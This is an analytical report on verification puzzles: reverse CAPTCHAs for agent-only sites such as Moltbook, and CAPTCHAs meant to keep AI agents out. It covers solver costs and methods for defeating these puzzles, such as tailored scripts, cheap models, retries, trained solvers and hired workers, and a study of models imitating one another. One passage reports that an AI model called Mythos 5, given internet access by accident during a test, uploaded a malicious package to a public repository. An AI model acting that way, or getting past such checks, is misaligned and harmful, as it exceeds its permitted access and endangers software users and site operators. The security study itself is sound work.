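Moltbook opened on January 28, 2026, as a network for agents only, but its sign-up involves people. According to Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, an agent registers with a single request, and its owner then confirms the registration by email and a post on X. After that, the agent regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and follows it.

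At first nothing prevented a person from posting directly through an agent's account on Moltbook. 10a Labs found in *When Agents Talk* (2026) that two accounts published 7,179 spam posts on January 31, 4,999 of them in one minute. The security company Wiz then discovered that Moltbook had left its database open, so anyone could pose as any agent. Gal Nagli of Wiz told Fortune (2026) that there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person. Schneier on Security's *On Moltbook* (2026) quotes an *MIT Technology Review* article reporting that people posing as bots wrote many of the viral comments.

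Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to estimate how common this was. Agents on Moltbook usually wake at fixed intervals, so Li reasoned that irregular posting suggests a person is prompting them. Li measured irregularity as the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by the average gap. Among 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li counted as autonomous, and 54.8% scored above 1, which Li counted as human-influenced. The rest were unclear.

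Moltbook went offline for 44 hours after the security breach, and owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Irregular accounts made up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours afterwards, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation, since accounts with an attentive person behind them would return first. But the outage could also distort the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for two weeks, apart from one 44-hour gap, would score about 1.02 if the gap counted, which would make it look human-influenced. The 54.8% may therefore be too high. It also includes people who prompt an agent to post, as well as people who write the posts themselves.

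Moltbook introduced a verification test in early February, according to 10a Labs. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes the instructions that researchers gave their own agents for passing it. The agent receives a short arithmetic problem full of stray symbols, finds the two numbers and the operation, and returns the result to two decimal places. It has five minutes to answer and is suspended after ten failures.

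The five-minute deadline is twice as long as Xu and colleagues calculated a person would need to read a whole passage of technical prose. A person can remove some symbols and do one sum in five minutes, and 10a Labs notes that people can pass the test by hand or with a language model. The deadline therefore doesn't keep people out. The January spam isn't evidence against the test, however, because it came before the test was introduced.

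Zerhoudi and colleagues measured what happened around February 25, when Moltbook's instruction file began to describe the test as required before posts become publicly visible. Some form of check was probably already running, because most posts from the week before are labeled "verified".

| | Week before | Week after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 12,176 | 31,629 |
| Verified | 60.3% | 27.6% |
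| Pending | 28.7% | 66.8% |
| Failed | 10.9% | 5.6% |
| Verified posts per day | about 7,300 | about 8,700 |

The number of verified posts rose by about a fifth while the total more than doubled, so most of the extra posts were still pending. Among posts that had passed or failed, the share that passed hardly changed, from 85% to 83%. Most of the accounts behind the pending posts had probably not attempted the puzzle, like the crawlers that never ran Anubis's JavaScript.

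Over the same two weeks, the share of posts that Moltbook flagged as spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6%, and Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that the test failed to reduce spam. Moltbook loosened its rules on following other agents at the same time, which could have caused some of the increase. The spam figure also appears to include pending posts, so it doesn't show how much spam reached readers. The "verified" label doesn't show whether the author was a person or an agent.

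At least one account that looked heavily automated failed the test. *Autoreflection* (2026), a study that follows individual Moltbook accounts, describes eudaemon_0, which posted 6,224 comments in eleven days, nearly half of them less than five seconds after the one before. Moltbook briefly suspended it for failing a verification challenge. The account had recommended a security arrangement that relies on disposable agents. According to *Autoreflection*, an agent set up that way couldn't answer a challenge that arrived as part of the site's content.

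## Can a puzzle tell a language model from a script or a cheaper model?

A deadline too short for a person to read a report doesn't stop a script, which works faster than any agent. A service that wants only agents therefore also needs a puzzle that ordinary code can't solve. If it wants every visitor to pay for a good model, the puzzle must also be too hard for cheaper models.

### What a short script can solve

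When Xu and colleagues proposed aCAPTCHA, they reviewed five reverse CAPTCHAs that other developers had already published.

| System | What the client has to do |
|---|---|
| ClawCha | Compute a hash and decode base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits |
| HumanProof | List prime numbers and return data in a fixed format |
| MoltCaptcha | Write text with a set number of characters whose character codes add up to a set total |
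| Agent Captcha | Transform data byte by byte, following written instructions |
| CaptchAI | Solve a hash puzzle within a time window |

They argue that a ten-line script could solve any of these without reasoning or memory. MoltCaptcha's task looks the most like writing, but code can satisfy its two numerical rules with nonsense. Computers store each character as a number, and a lowercase "d" is 100. If the test requires ten characters that add up to 1,000, ten d's will satisfy the rules. To reject that answer, the operator would need a person or a model to check whether the text makes sense. Agent Captcha comes closest to requiring a language model, because the client has to find the settings for the calculation in the written instructions. But Xu and colleagues think a simple parser could find those settings, and the rest is arithmetic.

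BOTCHA, a verification service for agent-only websites, combines both kinds of task. By default, the client must compute five SHA-256 hashes within half a second and answer three questions, such as logic puzzles and analogies, that its developers believe only language models can answer. Most models can't reply within half a second, so an agent can pass the hashing part only by running ordinary code prepared before the puzzle arrives. Ormandy's free virtual machine would finish the five hashes in 2.5 microseconds, so a script running there would have 200,000 times as long as it needs.

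BOTCHA's developers supply that code themselves, in a library that solves the challenges automatically. The example program on BOTCHA's Python page has four lines and calls no language model. A client can also skip the puzzle by paying a tenth of a cent in digital currency, which a script with a wallet can do as easily as an agent, so no client with a wallet needs to spend more than that on solving it. The developers write in *Identity Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that solving a challenge "proves you are a bot", and they use cryptographic signatures to establish which bot it is.

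Some puzzles don't need to keep scripts out. Product Hunt's *ClawCha* page describes the tool as a way to verify that "automated systems" are visiting, and its maker wanted to help agents create projects without people looking on. The developers of MoltBotcha, a similar project, set a stricter goal: a person who writes a script shouldn't be able to pass as an agent. A hashing task can't achieve that. A review on ClawHub, a registry of add-ons for AI agents, advises treating MoltCaptcha's results as "playful or advisory", because users might trust a pass too much or unfairly distrust a client that fails.

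### Reports that simple scripts misread

Xu and Li designed their puzzles to avoid the weakness that Xu and colleagues had found in the earlier ones. Their puzzles, such as the one about the two receptors, are hard for a script because it has difficulty understanding ordinary prose.

Before any client arrives, a language model writes 40 report templates with blanks in them, spread over five fields such as biochemistry and financial markets. It also supplies 208 names to fill the blanks, lists of permitted values, and 291 questions, each with a small function that computes the answer. When a client asks for access, the server fills a template at random and runs the question's function on the same values. The server, a computer with an Apple M5 chip, spent 0.33 milliseconds on each puzzle, about 1% of it on checking the reply.

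In the trial, eight language models and two scripts answered the same 100 questions, 20 from each field. Sixty questions asked for a value in the report, 20 asked for a comparison between two items, and 20 asked which item of a given type had the highest or lowest value. The reports had a median length of about 820 words. One script searched the report for words from the question and picked an answer from the text nearby. The other used fixed patterns to extract statements of the form "this item has this value", then looked up or compared the values.

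| Client | Correct | Median time | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 2.9 s | 1,381 | 200 |
| Grok-4.3 | 99% | 3.8 s | 1,509 | 308 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 96% | 2.3 s | 2,287 | 66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 95% | 1.6 s | 1,391 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M3.1-Flash | 85% | 1.4 s | 1,464 | 9 |
| Script using nearby words | 21% | 0.003 s | none | none |
| Script using fixed patterns | 4% | 0.002 s | none | none |

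The other three models scored between 98% and 100%. Together, the eight models got 772 of 800 answers right, or 96.5%. They used an average of 1,647 tokens per answer, about nine-tenths of them for reading.

Part of the better script's 21% could be luck. A script that picks one of the two names at random gets half the comparison questions right. The receptor report contains two items of each type, so random picks also get half of its questions about the highest or lowest value right. If every report were like that one, guessing on those 40 questions would score 20 points out of 100. An operator could remove most of this luck by asking only for reported values, which are much harder to guess.

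The trial is good evidence that the puzzles defeat simple scripts, so a correct reply probably means that a language model took part. It doesn't show which model, so an operator can't tell an expensive one from a cheap one. At least six of the eight models tested belong to product lines called Flash, Flash-Lite or Haiku, names that companies use for their smaller and cheaper models. Two of these six answered every question correctly, so a larger model could not have scored higher. Two others wrote 13 tokens or fewer per answer, hardly more than the answer itself.

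An attacker can pass the puzzle for the price of running a small model. If the model's tokens cost 50 cents per million, an answer costs about 0.08 cents. The same number of tokens at GPT-6.2 Astra's prices would cost about 1.75 cents, more than twenty times as much. An operator who assumes attackers pay the higher price will greatly overestimate their costs.

In the Hacker News discussion of Secilmis's sign-up test, eliemichel asked what would stop someone who used to write simple scripts from having a script call a language model a thousand times. At about 0.08 cents per answer, a thousand calls cost 82 cents. Browser Use developer gregpr07 thought the cost to honest users was very small, since token use matters little to most agents at current subsidised prices, but attackers benefit from the same low cost. Xu and Li argue that renting a model at least makes abuse more expensive than running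 a script alone, but how much more depends on how many operations one pass allows.

### Repeating the question

A client that fails can usually try again. If the server draws a fresh question each time, the attempts are independent, and a script with a 21% chance passes at least once in ten tries with probability

1 − 0.79¹⁰ ≈ 0.90.

Ten tries take the script about 30 milliseconds. The operator can require three correct answers in a row, which reduces the script's chance of passing to about 0.9% (0.21³). But under that rule, an honest agent whose model is right 96.5% of the time would fail about 10% of the time (1 − 0.965³), and one that runs on MiniMax-M3.1-Flash would fail 39% of the time.

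It works better to ask more questions and forgive a few mistakes. The table compares this with the other two rules.

| Rule | Script passes | Average model passes | MiniMax-M3.1-Flash passes | Tokens for an average model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 21% | 96.5% | 85% | 1,600 |
| Three correct in a row | 0.9% | 90% | 61% | 4,900 |
| At least 8 of 10 correct | 0.01% | 99.6% | 82% | 16,500 |

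The 8-out-of-10 rule makes both errors rarer than the three-in-a-row rule, but an honest agent has to use more than three times as many tokens. Even at a small model's price, the ten questions cost about 0.8 cents, which is too much if each pass covers only one short message.

No rule of this kind works without a limit on attempts. Under the rule of three, a script that keeps retrying has a 94% chance of passing within 300 sessions, which take about a second of computing. Under the rule of 8 out of 10, it would need nearly 9,000 sessions on average, which would still take less than five minutes of computing. A site would probably notice thousands of failures from one address, but an attacker could spread them across many addresses.

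Xu and Li suggest that the operator also test each puzzle on simple solvers in advance and discard it if one of them succeeds. At the speeds they measured, running both scripts takes about 5 milliseconds per puzzle, some fifteen times as long as making and checking it but still little time. Discarding the puzzles they solve would bring both scripts' scores down to zero, but it wouldn't protect against a script that the operator hasn't thought of.

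An honest agent's failures may also depend on the subject. Of Claude Haiku's four failures, two came on food-safety questions that its safety filter blocked. The trial had only 20 food-safety questions, so the rate is uncertain. But if the filter blocks one in ten, a site that asked only food-safety questions and required three correct answers in a row would turn away at least 27% of agents running on this model. Asking more questions on the same subject doesn't solve the problem, because the model's chance of failure is high on each one. An operator should mix subjects, or choose ones that no safety filter is likely to block.

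### Learning the templates

Xu and Li tested general scripts, and a script written for their puzzles could do much better. In the receptor report, one sentence gives the measurements for CXCR4 and another gives those for GABA-A, and each starts with "Receptor" and the receptor's name. A script can answer the question by finding these two sentences and comparing the numbers after "IC50". The server draws new values each time but puts them into the same sentences, so the script works for every puzzle made from this template.

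An attacker could collect the templates by requesting puzzles without answering them. If the server picks among 40 templates at random, about 120 requests would reveal 95% of them. If all 291 questions are equally likely, seeing every one would take about 1,800 requests, or half an hour at one request per second.

The attacker then has to write the rules, which a language model can do. Suppose it uses 10,000 output tokens per template. At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million, the rules for all 40 templates cost $16, and the finished script costs almost nothing to run. A small model at 0.08 cents per answer reaches the same $16 after about 19,000 answers, so a large scraper would prefer to write the script, and an occasional abuser would use the small model.

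agentproof, a free Python library for building such tests, makes this kind of attack easy to see. One of its puzzles consists of short lines in which digits replace some of the letters, so that "amber" might appear as "4Mb3R". Some lines each contain a numbered slot, a colour and a word, and others contain the instructions. The client has to keep the words marked amber, put them in order of slot number, and return them in capitals joined by hyphens. The answer to the printed example is EMBER-HARBOR-SIGNAL. A script could change the digits back into letters, pick out the amber lines and sort them, without reading the instructions.

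Anyone can install agentproof and use the named template to generate as many practice puzzles as they like, with the answers. Xu and Li avoid this problem by keeping their templates secret, so each operator needs a private library. Agentproof's developers state that it doesn't protect against every scripted solver and that a pass doesn't prove which model a client uses.

Having a model write every puzzle from scratch would leave no templates to learn. The reasoning gates that Kumar and colleagues proposed come close to this, but o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write each rebus, which costs 4.9 cents at $10 per million tokens. Xu and Li's server makes and checks a puzzle for about a ten-millionth as much, at five cents per hour for a processor core. The operator has to choose between puzzles that cost almost nothing but follow a pattern and patternless puzzles that can cost more to write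 than to answer with a small model.

A compromise is to have a model write new templates from time to time, as Xu and Li recommend. If each template and its questions take 5,000 tokens to write, a new set of 40 costs $8 at Astra's price. An operator could afford to replace the set every day, and the attacker would then have to spend $16 a day on new rules. That is worthwhile only for an attacker who needs more than about 19,000 answers a day, and smaller attackers would go back to renting a model. Frequent replacement can therefore keep most attackers from using tailored scripts, but it can't raise their cost above the price of the cheapest model that answers correctly.

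The estimate assumes that writing rules stays as expensive as in this example. Rules that tolerate small changes in wording might still work after the templates have been replaced several times, especially if the same model writes every set and tends to use similar sentences. Nobody has tested how long a tailored script would keep working.

### When the specialised program is better than the model

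Some puzzles also suit a program better than a language model. A short program can solve any ordinary Sudoku by trying digits and backtracking when one doesn't fit, and a simple search can find the way through a maze. A reasoning model might use thousands of tokens on either.

Fehrensen and Hubler (2026), in *Breaking Darknet CAPTCHAs with general purpose LLM*, measured such a difference on CAPTCHAs from darknet sites. One type shows a round picture with its centre rotated out of place, and the visitor has to turn it back by a multiple of 45 degrees. Ordinary image-processing code solved all ten test puzzles in 0.006 seconds each. The language models solved fewer and took much longer.

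| Solver | Rotation puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Script | 10 of 10 | 0.006 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 of 10 | 67 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with the script as a tool | 8 of 10 | 75 s |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 10 | 3.3 s |
| GPT-4o with the script as a tool | 10 of 10 | 3.1 s |

GPT-4o alone did no better than guessing among the eight possible answers. With the script, it scored 100% because it accepted every answer the script gave. Gemini 3.1 Pro rejected some of the script's correct answers. In one case, the picture lined up best at about 129 degrees, but the website accepted only multiples of 45, so the script proposed 135. Gemini detected the slight mismatch and chose 315 degrees instead. When Fehrensen and Hubler repeated the experiment with the exact angle, Gemini accepted every proposal.

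A service for agents that used this puzzle would admit every script and turn away most agents that lacked the right tool. Gemini used about 9,400 tokens per puzzle, so an operator who looked only at the model's bill would overestimate the cost to an attacker who has the script. Once the script exists, an agent can use it too.

The script's advantage depends on the type of puzzle. For a puzzle that involved picking out the squares with insects, in photographs, drawings and pixel art, Fehrensen and Hubler expected traditional image processing to fail and tested only models. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all ten puzzles, and GPT-4o solved eight. Tasks that depend on recognising meaning, such as this one and the reports, are therefore better candidates for separating models from scripts. But a small model specialised in recognising insects, which the study did not test, might do as well as a general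 one at a much lower cost. With only ten puzzles per type, the success rates are also uncertain: a solver that gets 7 right could have a true success rate anywhere from about 40% to 90%.

### Can one model pass as another?

Some services might want to know which model a client runs on. For example, a marketplace that pays for work by a top model would want to detect sellers who use a cheaper one. A puzzle with a short answer can't distinguish two models that both answer correctly, but a conversation gives more evidence.

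Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, had models judge one another in conversation. In each game, the judge talked to a partner that was either another copy of its own model or a different model with instructions to imitate it. The judge could ask anything, for up to 40 turns, and then had to decide whether the partner was the same model. The two cases are equally likely, so a judge that guesses is right half the time. An imitator passes if

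Pr[judge is right] ≤ 1/2 + ε,

where ε is a small allowance that the tester chooses. The researchers ran 2,160 games among nine models. The table shows how often two of the strongest judges accepted a partner as a copy of themselves.

| Partner | Judge: Claude Opus 4.6 | Judge: Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| A real copy of the judge | 39 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40 of 40 | 28 of 40 |
| The other judge's model | 18 of 40 | 17 of 40 |
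| Qwen3 32B | 1 of 25 | 0 of 25 |
| Ministral 8B | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Claude Opus 4.6 accepted GPT-5.4 as a copy of itself every time, slightly more often than it accepted a real copy. Both judges almost always detected the two small models. A strong judge can apparently exclude a much weaker imitator, but not one of similar strength.

A judge can also avoid being fooled by rejecting nearly every candidate. GPT-5.4 accepted Gemini in only 2 of 38 games and Claude Opus in 1 of 40, but it also rejected copies of itself, which it was supposed to accept, in 32 of 39.

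How well a model imitates other models doesn't closely follow its general ability. Averaged over all the other judges, GPT-5.4 fooled the judge in 91% of games and Ministral 8B in 38%. DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked below Claude Opus 4.6 on three outside leaderboards but fooled judges slightly more often (75% of games compared with 72%).

Much of what the judges detected was style. When the researchers told Claude Opus to ignore tone, formatting and questions of identity, and to judge only by how well the partner performed tasks, it spotted Gemini in 1 game out of 25, compared with 22 of 40 without that instruction. Its success against Qwen3 32B fell from 24 of 25 to 7 of 25. Encouraging it to ask the hardest questions it could check raised its results to 5 of 25 against Gemini and 15 of 25 against Qwen. A puzzle answer such as "CXCR4" has no style, so it gives a server even less evidence about the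 model than Claude Opus had in these games.

Longer conversations helped strong judges. Claude Opus spotted Gemini 40% of the time after one question and 90% of the time after three or more. But when Gemini had a chance to talk to a copy of Claude Opus before the game, Claude Opus could hardly tell the two apart. An attacker could practise the same way, since anyone can pay to use a commercial model.

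A website that used such conversations would also have to pay for the judge. Because the judge reads everything its partner writes and writes its own questions, the website could pay as much as the client. The method might suit a marketplace that checks each seller once, but it would be too expensive for a page that receives a million requests a day.

Mitropolsky and colleagues had to rule out contact with the real model during the game, because an imitator could otherwise relay every question to that model and match it perfectly. A website can't enforce that rule. A seller could rent the expensive model for the few minutes of the test, then do all the paid work with a cheap one.

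## Can a puzzle be cheap for people and too expensive for agents?

Ticket shops and free email services usually want to admit people and keep programs out, but they can no longer count on programs failing their puzzles. In 2025, people solved 93.3% of the puzzles in Open CaptchaWorld, a collection of interactive CAPTCHAs, while the best agent solved about 40%, according to *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*, from MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi. By early 2026, leading models were solving all of the collection's animal-picking puzzles and 80–90% of its bingo puzzles, the same research group reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*.

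Some designers accept that a machine may solve the puzzle, as long as solving it costs more than access is worth. *Perceptual Gaps* (Chong, 2026) likens this to proof of work. A puzzle can raise the cost of each request by making each attempt expensive or by making the agent fail often.

### Twenty-seven kinds of puzzle

The MBZUAI team first looked at why agents do so well on the older puzzles. In a bingo puzzle, an agent reads the grid from a screenshot, lists the possible swaps, finds one that completes a row and clicks two cells. Each step is short, and the agent can check it before starting the next.

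The team therefore designed 27 new types of puzzle around things that agents do badly: reading depth, shadows and reflections, combining information that appears over time, counting exactly, remembering intermediate results, and moving the mouse precisely. In one type, the visitor follows a die as it rolls along a path and reports the number on top at the end. In another, the visitor counts the holes in a set of shapes. Several use shapes that are visible only because their dots move differently from the background, so any single screenshot looks like noise. In others, the visitor drags jigsaw pieces into place or clicks red dots before they vanish.

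Programs generate 25 of the 27 types. The program that draws a puzzle also works out the answer from the puzzle's rules, so nobody has to label the answers, and the supply is practically unlimited. People made the puzzles for the other two types, which involve mirrors and shadows.

The team kept a puzzle type only if Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved fewer than 30% of the pilot puzzles and people solved more than 90%. This selection makes the results look somewhat better than they should, since the team had already discarded the types Gemini 3 Flash did well on. But it can't explain why five other models, which weren't used in the selection, also did badly.

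### Dollars per pass

People solved 98.8% of the puzzles in the main human trial, in 31 seconds on average. Six models, all controlling a browser through the same software, solved between 0.9% and 5.9%. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to its highest reasoning effort, did best and cost $3,122 to run.

The total bills aren't comparable because GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted only 135 puzzles, while the other models attempted 519. The table therefore shows each model's cost per puzzle and per pass, with the number of passes calculated from the published success rates for each puzzle type.

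| Model | Puzzles | Passes | Total bill | Cost per attempt | Cost per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 135 | 8 | $3,122 | $23.13 | $390 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 135 | 4 | $224 | $1.66 | $56 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 519 | 6 | $50.10 | $0.10 | $8.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 519 | 5 | $28.30 | $0.05 | $5.66 |
| Doubao Seed 1.8 | 519 | 6 | $26.60 | $0.05 | $4.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 519 | 14 | $6.50 | $0.01 | $0.46 |

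An attacker would choose Gemini 3 Flash, which passed less often than GPT-5.2 but cost about 1/800 as much per pass. Deterrence therefore depends on Gemini 3 Flash's cost of 46 cents per pass. At $15 an hour, the 31 seconds a person spends are worth about 13 cents, so the solver gap in money is about 3.5, not the 3,000 calculated from GPT-5.2's cost.

These figures are rough. GPT-5.2 passed only eight times, so its true cost could be anywhere from about $200 to $900 per pass. In a separate comparison that used the same browser software, Claude Opus 4.5 passed only two of the 135 puzzles, which would double its cost per pass. The figure of 1.25 cents per attempt for Gemini 3 Flash also looks low. The model wrote an average of about 18,500 reasoning tokens at this effort, so even if the screenshots were free, it would have cost less than 70 cents per million tokens. At the $10 per million that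 OpenAI charges for GPT-6.2 Sol's output, the reasoning would cost 18.5 cents per attempt and nearly $7 per pass.

How well the test identifies people depends on how many agents try it. If 1,000 people and 10,000 agents running on Gemini 3 Flash each tried once, about 990 people and 270 agents would get in, so about a fifth of those admitted would be agents. Agents could also retry unless the site limited their attempts.

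### More effort from the same model

The team concludes that attacks will stay prohibitively expensive "regardless of the compute budget allocated". Its main evidence is a trial of Gemini 3 Flash at four effort levels.

| Effort | Reasoning tokens per puzzle | Passed | Reasoning tokens per pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | none | 0.6% | none |
| Low | 5,300 | 1.9% | 280,000 |
| Medium | 12,900 | 2.5% | 520,000 |
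| High | 18,500 | 3.2% | 580,000 |

Higher effort raised the pass rate, but a pass took twice as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low. This is good evidence that Gemini 3 Flash couldn't solve these puzzles just by reasoning more. In one jigsaw, for example, the agent looked at the right part of the page but pressed the submit button without dragging a piece, so more thinking about the picture wouldn't have helped.

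Claude Opus 4.5 solved three of its five static jigsaws, while GPT-5.2 solved none and cost fourteen times as much. The jigsaws apparently test whether a model knows how to drag things in a browser, and some models already knew how. Results also depended on the software that connects the model to the browser. Of the 135 puzzles, Claude Opus 4.5 passed none with one product, two with another and six with Anthropic's Claude Cowork.

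Extra reasoning has helped a great deal on other puzzles. *An AI CAPTCHA solver talked itself out of the right answer* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the darknet CAPTCHA study by Fehrensen and Hubler, in which xAI's model Grok went from nearly useless to nearly perfect at picking out insects once the researchers switched on its reasoning mode. Without it, Grok had recognised the insects but misnumbered the squares.

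Long reasoning also takes time. Models that reason at length needed 16 to 77 minutes for a hard Next-Gen puzzle, although some of that was waiting, because a single GPT-5.2 step could be delayed by up to an hour on OpenAI's side. A ten-minute limit would shut out such an agent without troubling people, who averaged two minutes on the slowest type of puzzle. According to Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, GPT-5 did much worse than two rival models on Google's reCAPTCHA v2, a widely used picture test, because its reasoning ran past the time limit. But a limit only steers attackers towards quicker models. The United Nations University's *captchas losing ground to ai* describes a tool that uses a general vision model to pick the squares in the same test within two or three seconds.

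### ASCII art and overlapping voices

In April 2026, Chong tested two other tasks, on the theory that evolution has made people especially good at seeing shapes and following voices. The first was reading ASCII art, large letters built out of keyboard characters. Each puzzle spelled out 7 to 15 random letters and digits in one of more than 50 styles, and the server took 0.011 seconds to make it. No model solved any of the puzzles as text. When the puzzles were shown as pictures, the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 0.16% of them.

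In the second task, a synthetic voice read an everyday question aloud, with five written answers to choose from, so a guess is right 20% of the time. Chong then added café noise, random hiss, or the voices of two other people talking.

| Model | Clear voice | Café noise | Hiss | Other voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Audio Mini | 46% | 23% | 20% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75% | 50% | 59% | 48% |
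| Voxtral Small | 73% | 31% | 46% | 40% |

A model that is right half the time passes after two attempts on average, so a single question is hardly a barrier. Requiring three correct answers in a row would lower Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate to 11% with other voices. Each clip takes about two seconds to synthesise, so a puzzle with three voices takes about six seconds of server time, while Gemini 3 Flash took 6.8 seconds to answer. The operator would have to reuse clips to gain any advantage in computing.

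Chong didn't measure how well people do on either task and relied on the impression that the ASCII art is easy to read. A single letter may be easy, but a visitor has to read every letter correctly. Someone who reads each character correctly 98% of the time would get an eleven-character puzzle right only 80% of the time.

The study also doesn't support Chong's expectation that these puzzles will still be costly for models once they can solve them. The models took between 1.8 and 5.9 seconds to misread a picture, and a failed attempt is poor evidence of what a successful one would cost. ASCII art currently keeps models out because they can't read it, and Chong expects further training to fix this. A script may also be able to solve the puzzles without a model. The letters come from a public software library, so the script could compare the text with the library's patterns, but Chong tested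 only language models.

### Newer models and trained solvers

Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the Next-Gen puzzles on models released since February 2026, so the evidence about newer models comes from other puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten kinds of interactive CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 74% and GPT-5.4 70%, though the scores fell when the site also checked how the agent had moved and clicked. *Correct Answers, Closed Gates* (Song, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a later test with such checks, in which GPT-5.4 scored 11.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 66.7% with the same agent software. GPT-5.5 also used about a third fewer tokens per attempt.

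爱范儿's *GPT-6击穿48道地狱级验证码，最聪明的AI，遇上最笨的人类* (2026) reported that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra completed all 48 levels of *I'm Not a Robot*, a browser game that parodies CAPTCHAs. The levels, which include drawing a perfect circle, parking a car and repeating a sequence of sounds, broadly resemble the Next-Gen puzzles. The report doesn't include the cost, and one completed game doesn't show how many attempts an agent would need on a live site.

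Some puzzles still hinder AI agents. In *DarKnight* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved fewer than half of a set of heavily defended dark-web CAPTCHAs. *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too* (Capelouto, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 got stuck on a CAPTCHA when it tried to register with PyPI, an index of Python software, during a test that had accidentally given it internet access. The CAPTCHA seems to have only delayed it, because Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) records that Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

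An attacker can also pay to train a solver, which the effort trial didn't cover. A generator that produces unlimited puzzles with known answers also produces unlimited training data. Two groups have built their own generators and trained models on the puzzles.

| | Before training | After training | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with 32 billion parameters, 7 puzzle types | 39.3% | 84.2% | 56.8% | not tested |
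| Model with 9 billion parameters, 20 puzzle types | 11.4% | 71.7% | between 49.4% and 69.2% | 94.1% |

The first row comes from *CAPTCHA Solving for Native GUI Agents* (Chen, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) and the second from *CaptchaArena* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026). Both papers tested the models on new puzzles from the generators that made the training puzzles. The small model overtook the commercial ones on the kinds of puzzle it was trained on. Part of its gain came from learning to press the submit button, which it had rarely done before.

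The training carried over unevenly to other puzzles. Across 26 CAPTCHA types from real websites, Chen and colleagues' larger model gained about 11 percentage points on average. After training, it improved from 16% to 80% on one sliding puzzle but solved none of another type. An operator can therefore get some protection by introducing new types, until someone trains a model on those too. No one seems to have trained a model on the Next-Gen generators.

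The MBZUAI team ran a milder version of the test. It gave Gemini 3 Flash a hint for each puzzle type, which a stronger model had written from the generator's code. The overall pass rate rose from 3.2% to 6.4%, but nearly all of the gain came from the red-dot game, where the model went from 15% to 100%. Of the other 26 types, six improved, six got worse and the rest stayed the same. An operator could drop the red-dot game and lose little. If it kept the game and let visitors ask for a different puzzle, an agent could keep asking until it got a red-dot game, then pass for little more than a cent, based on the average cost per attempt.

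### Hiring a person instead

An attacker facing a 46-cent puzzle can hire a human solving service for less than any of these models would cost. These services charge $1 to $4 per thousand puzzles, or 0.1 to 0.4 cents each, compared with about $1 per thousand in 2010.

Next-Gen puzzles take longer than the distorted words of 2010, which the median human service solved in 14 seconds. If the price rises in proportion to the time, a 31-second puzzle would cost 0.2 to 0.9 cents. This fits the case of Microsoft's cat pictures, for which one service charged double its usual rate. A hired worker would then be 50 to 200 times cheaper than Gemini 3 Flash, and about 40,000 times cheaper than GPT-5.2 even at 0.9 cents.

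Hired workers therefore limit the cost a puzzle can impose to around one cent, however badly models do on it. Language models have often cost more than workers even on ordinary CAPTCHAs. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) lists two earlier model-based solvers that cost 2.4 cents and 3 to 13 cents per puzzle.

A cap of one cent still deters some abuse. The link spammer in the earlier illustration gains $0.0002 per post. If a pass covered 100 posts, the spammer would gain two cents and would pay the worker. If it covered only four, the spammer would gain 0.08 cents and give up. The ticket reseller would pay in either case.

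The cap could be higher if the puzzles are hard to relay to human workers. An attacker can send a worker a picture of a distorted word and get the word back. A jigsaw or a game with vanishing dots needs somebody to drag and click on the live page, and the delay of a remote connection might spoil the timing. Workers have often avoided this by solving the puzzle on their own machines and sending back the pass. The Next-Gen design gives each puzzle a one-time code and a short time limit, which prevents reuse of a solution but doesn't stop a worker from handing over a fresh one. Tying the pass to the session that requested the puzzle would stop that. The attacker would then have to give the worker remote control of a browser, and nobody has published a price for that service.

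When clients pay human workers to solve the puzzles, the test would let in all of those clients, including AI agents, because it detects who solved the puzzle rather than who is visiting.

The operator can't get around the cap by making the puzzle longer, because the attacker's worker does the same work as an honest visitor for less pay. At today's prices, and assuming 14 seconds per solution, each extra second costs the attacker 0.007 to 0.029 cents. If the visitor's time is worth $15 an hour, the same second costs them 0.42 cents, or 15 to 58 times as much.

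Cheap human labour also makes training a solver less attractive, as it did with special software in 2010. If training cost $5,000 and the solver then ran for free, an attacker who could otherwise hire people at 0.4 cents a pass would need 1.25 million passes to break even. A large solving service sells that many, so it could spread the cost of training one model over all its customers.

### What honest visitors pay

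The 98.8% pass rate and the 31-second average come from 268 attempts by people with a background in computer science. Times varied widely by puzzle type. Matching views of a three-dimensional wire frame took two minutes, and counting routes on a subway map took 71 seconds. At the 31-second average, a site with 2,000 visitors a day would use about 17 hours of people's time daily.

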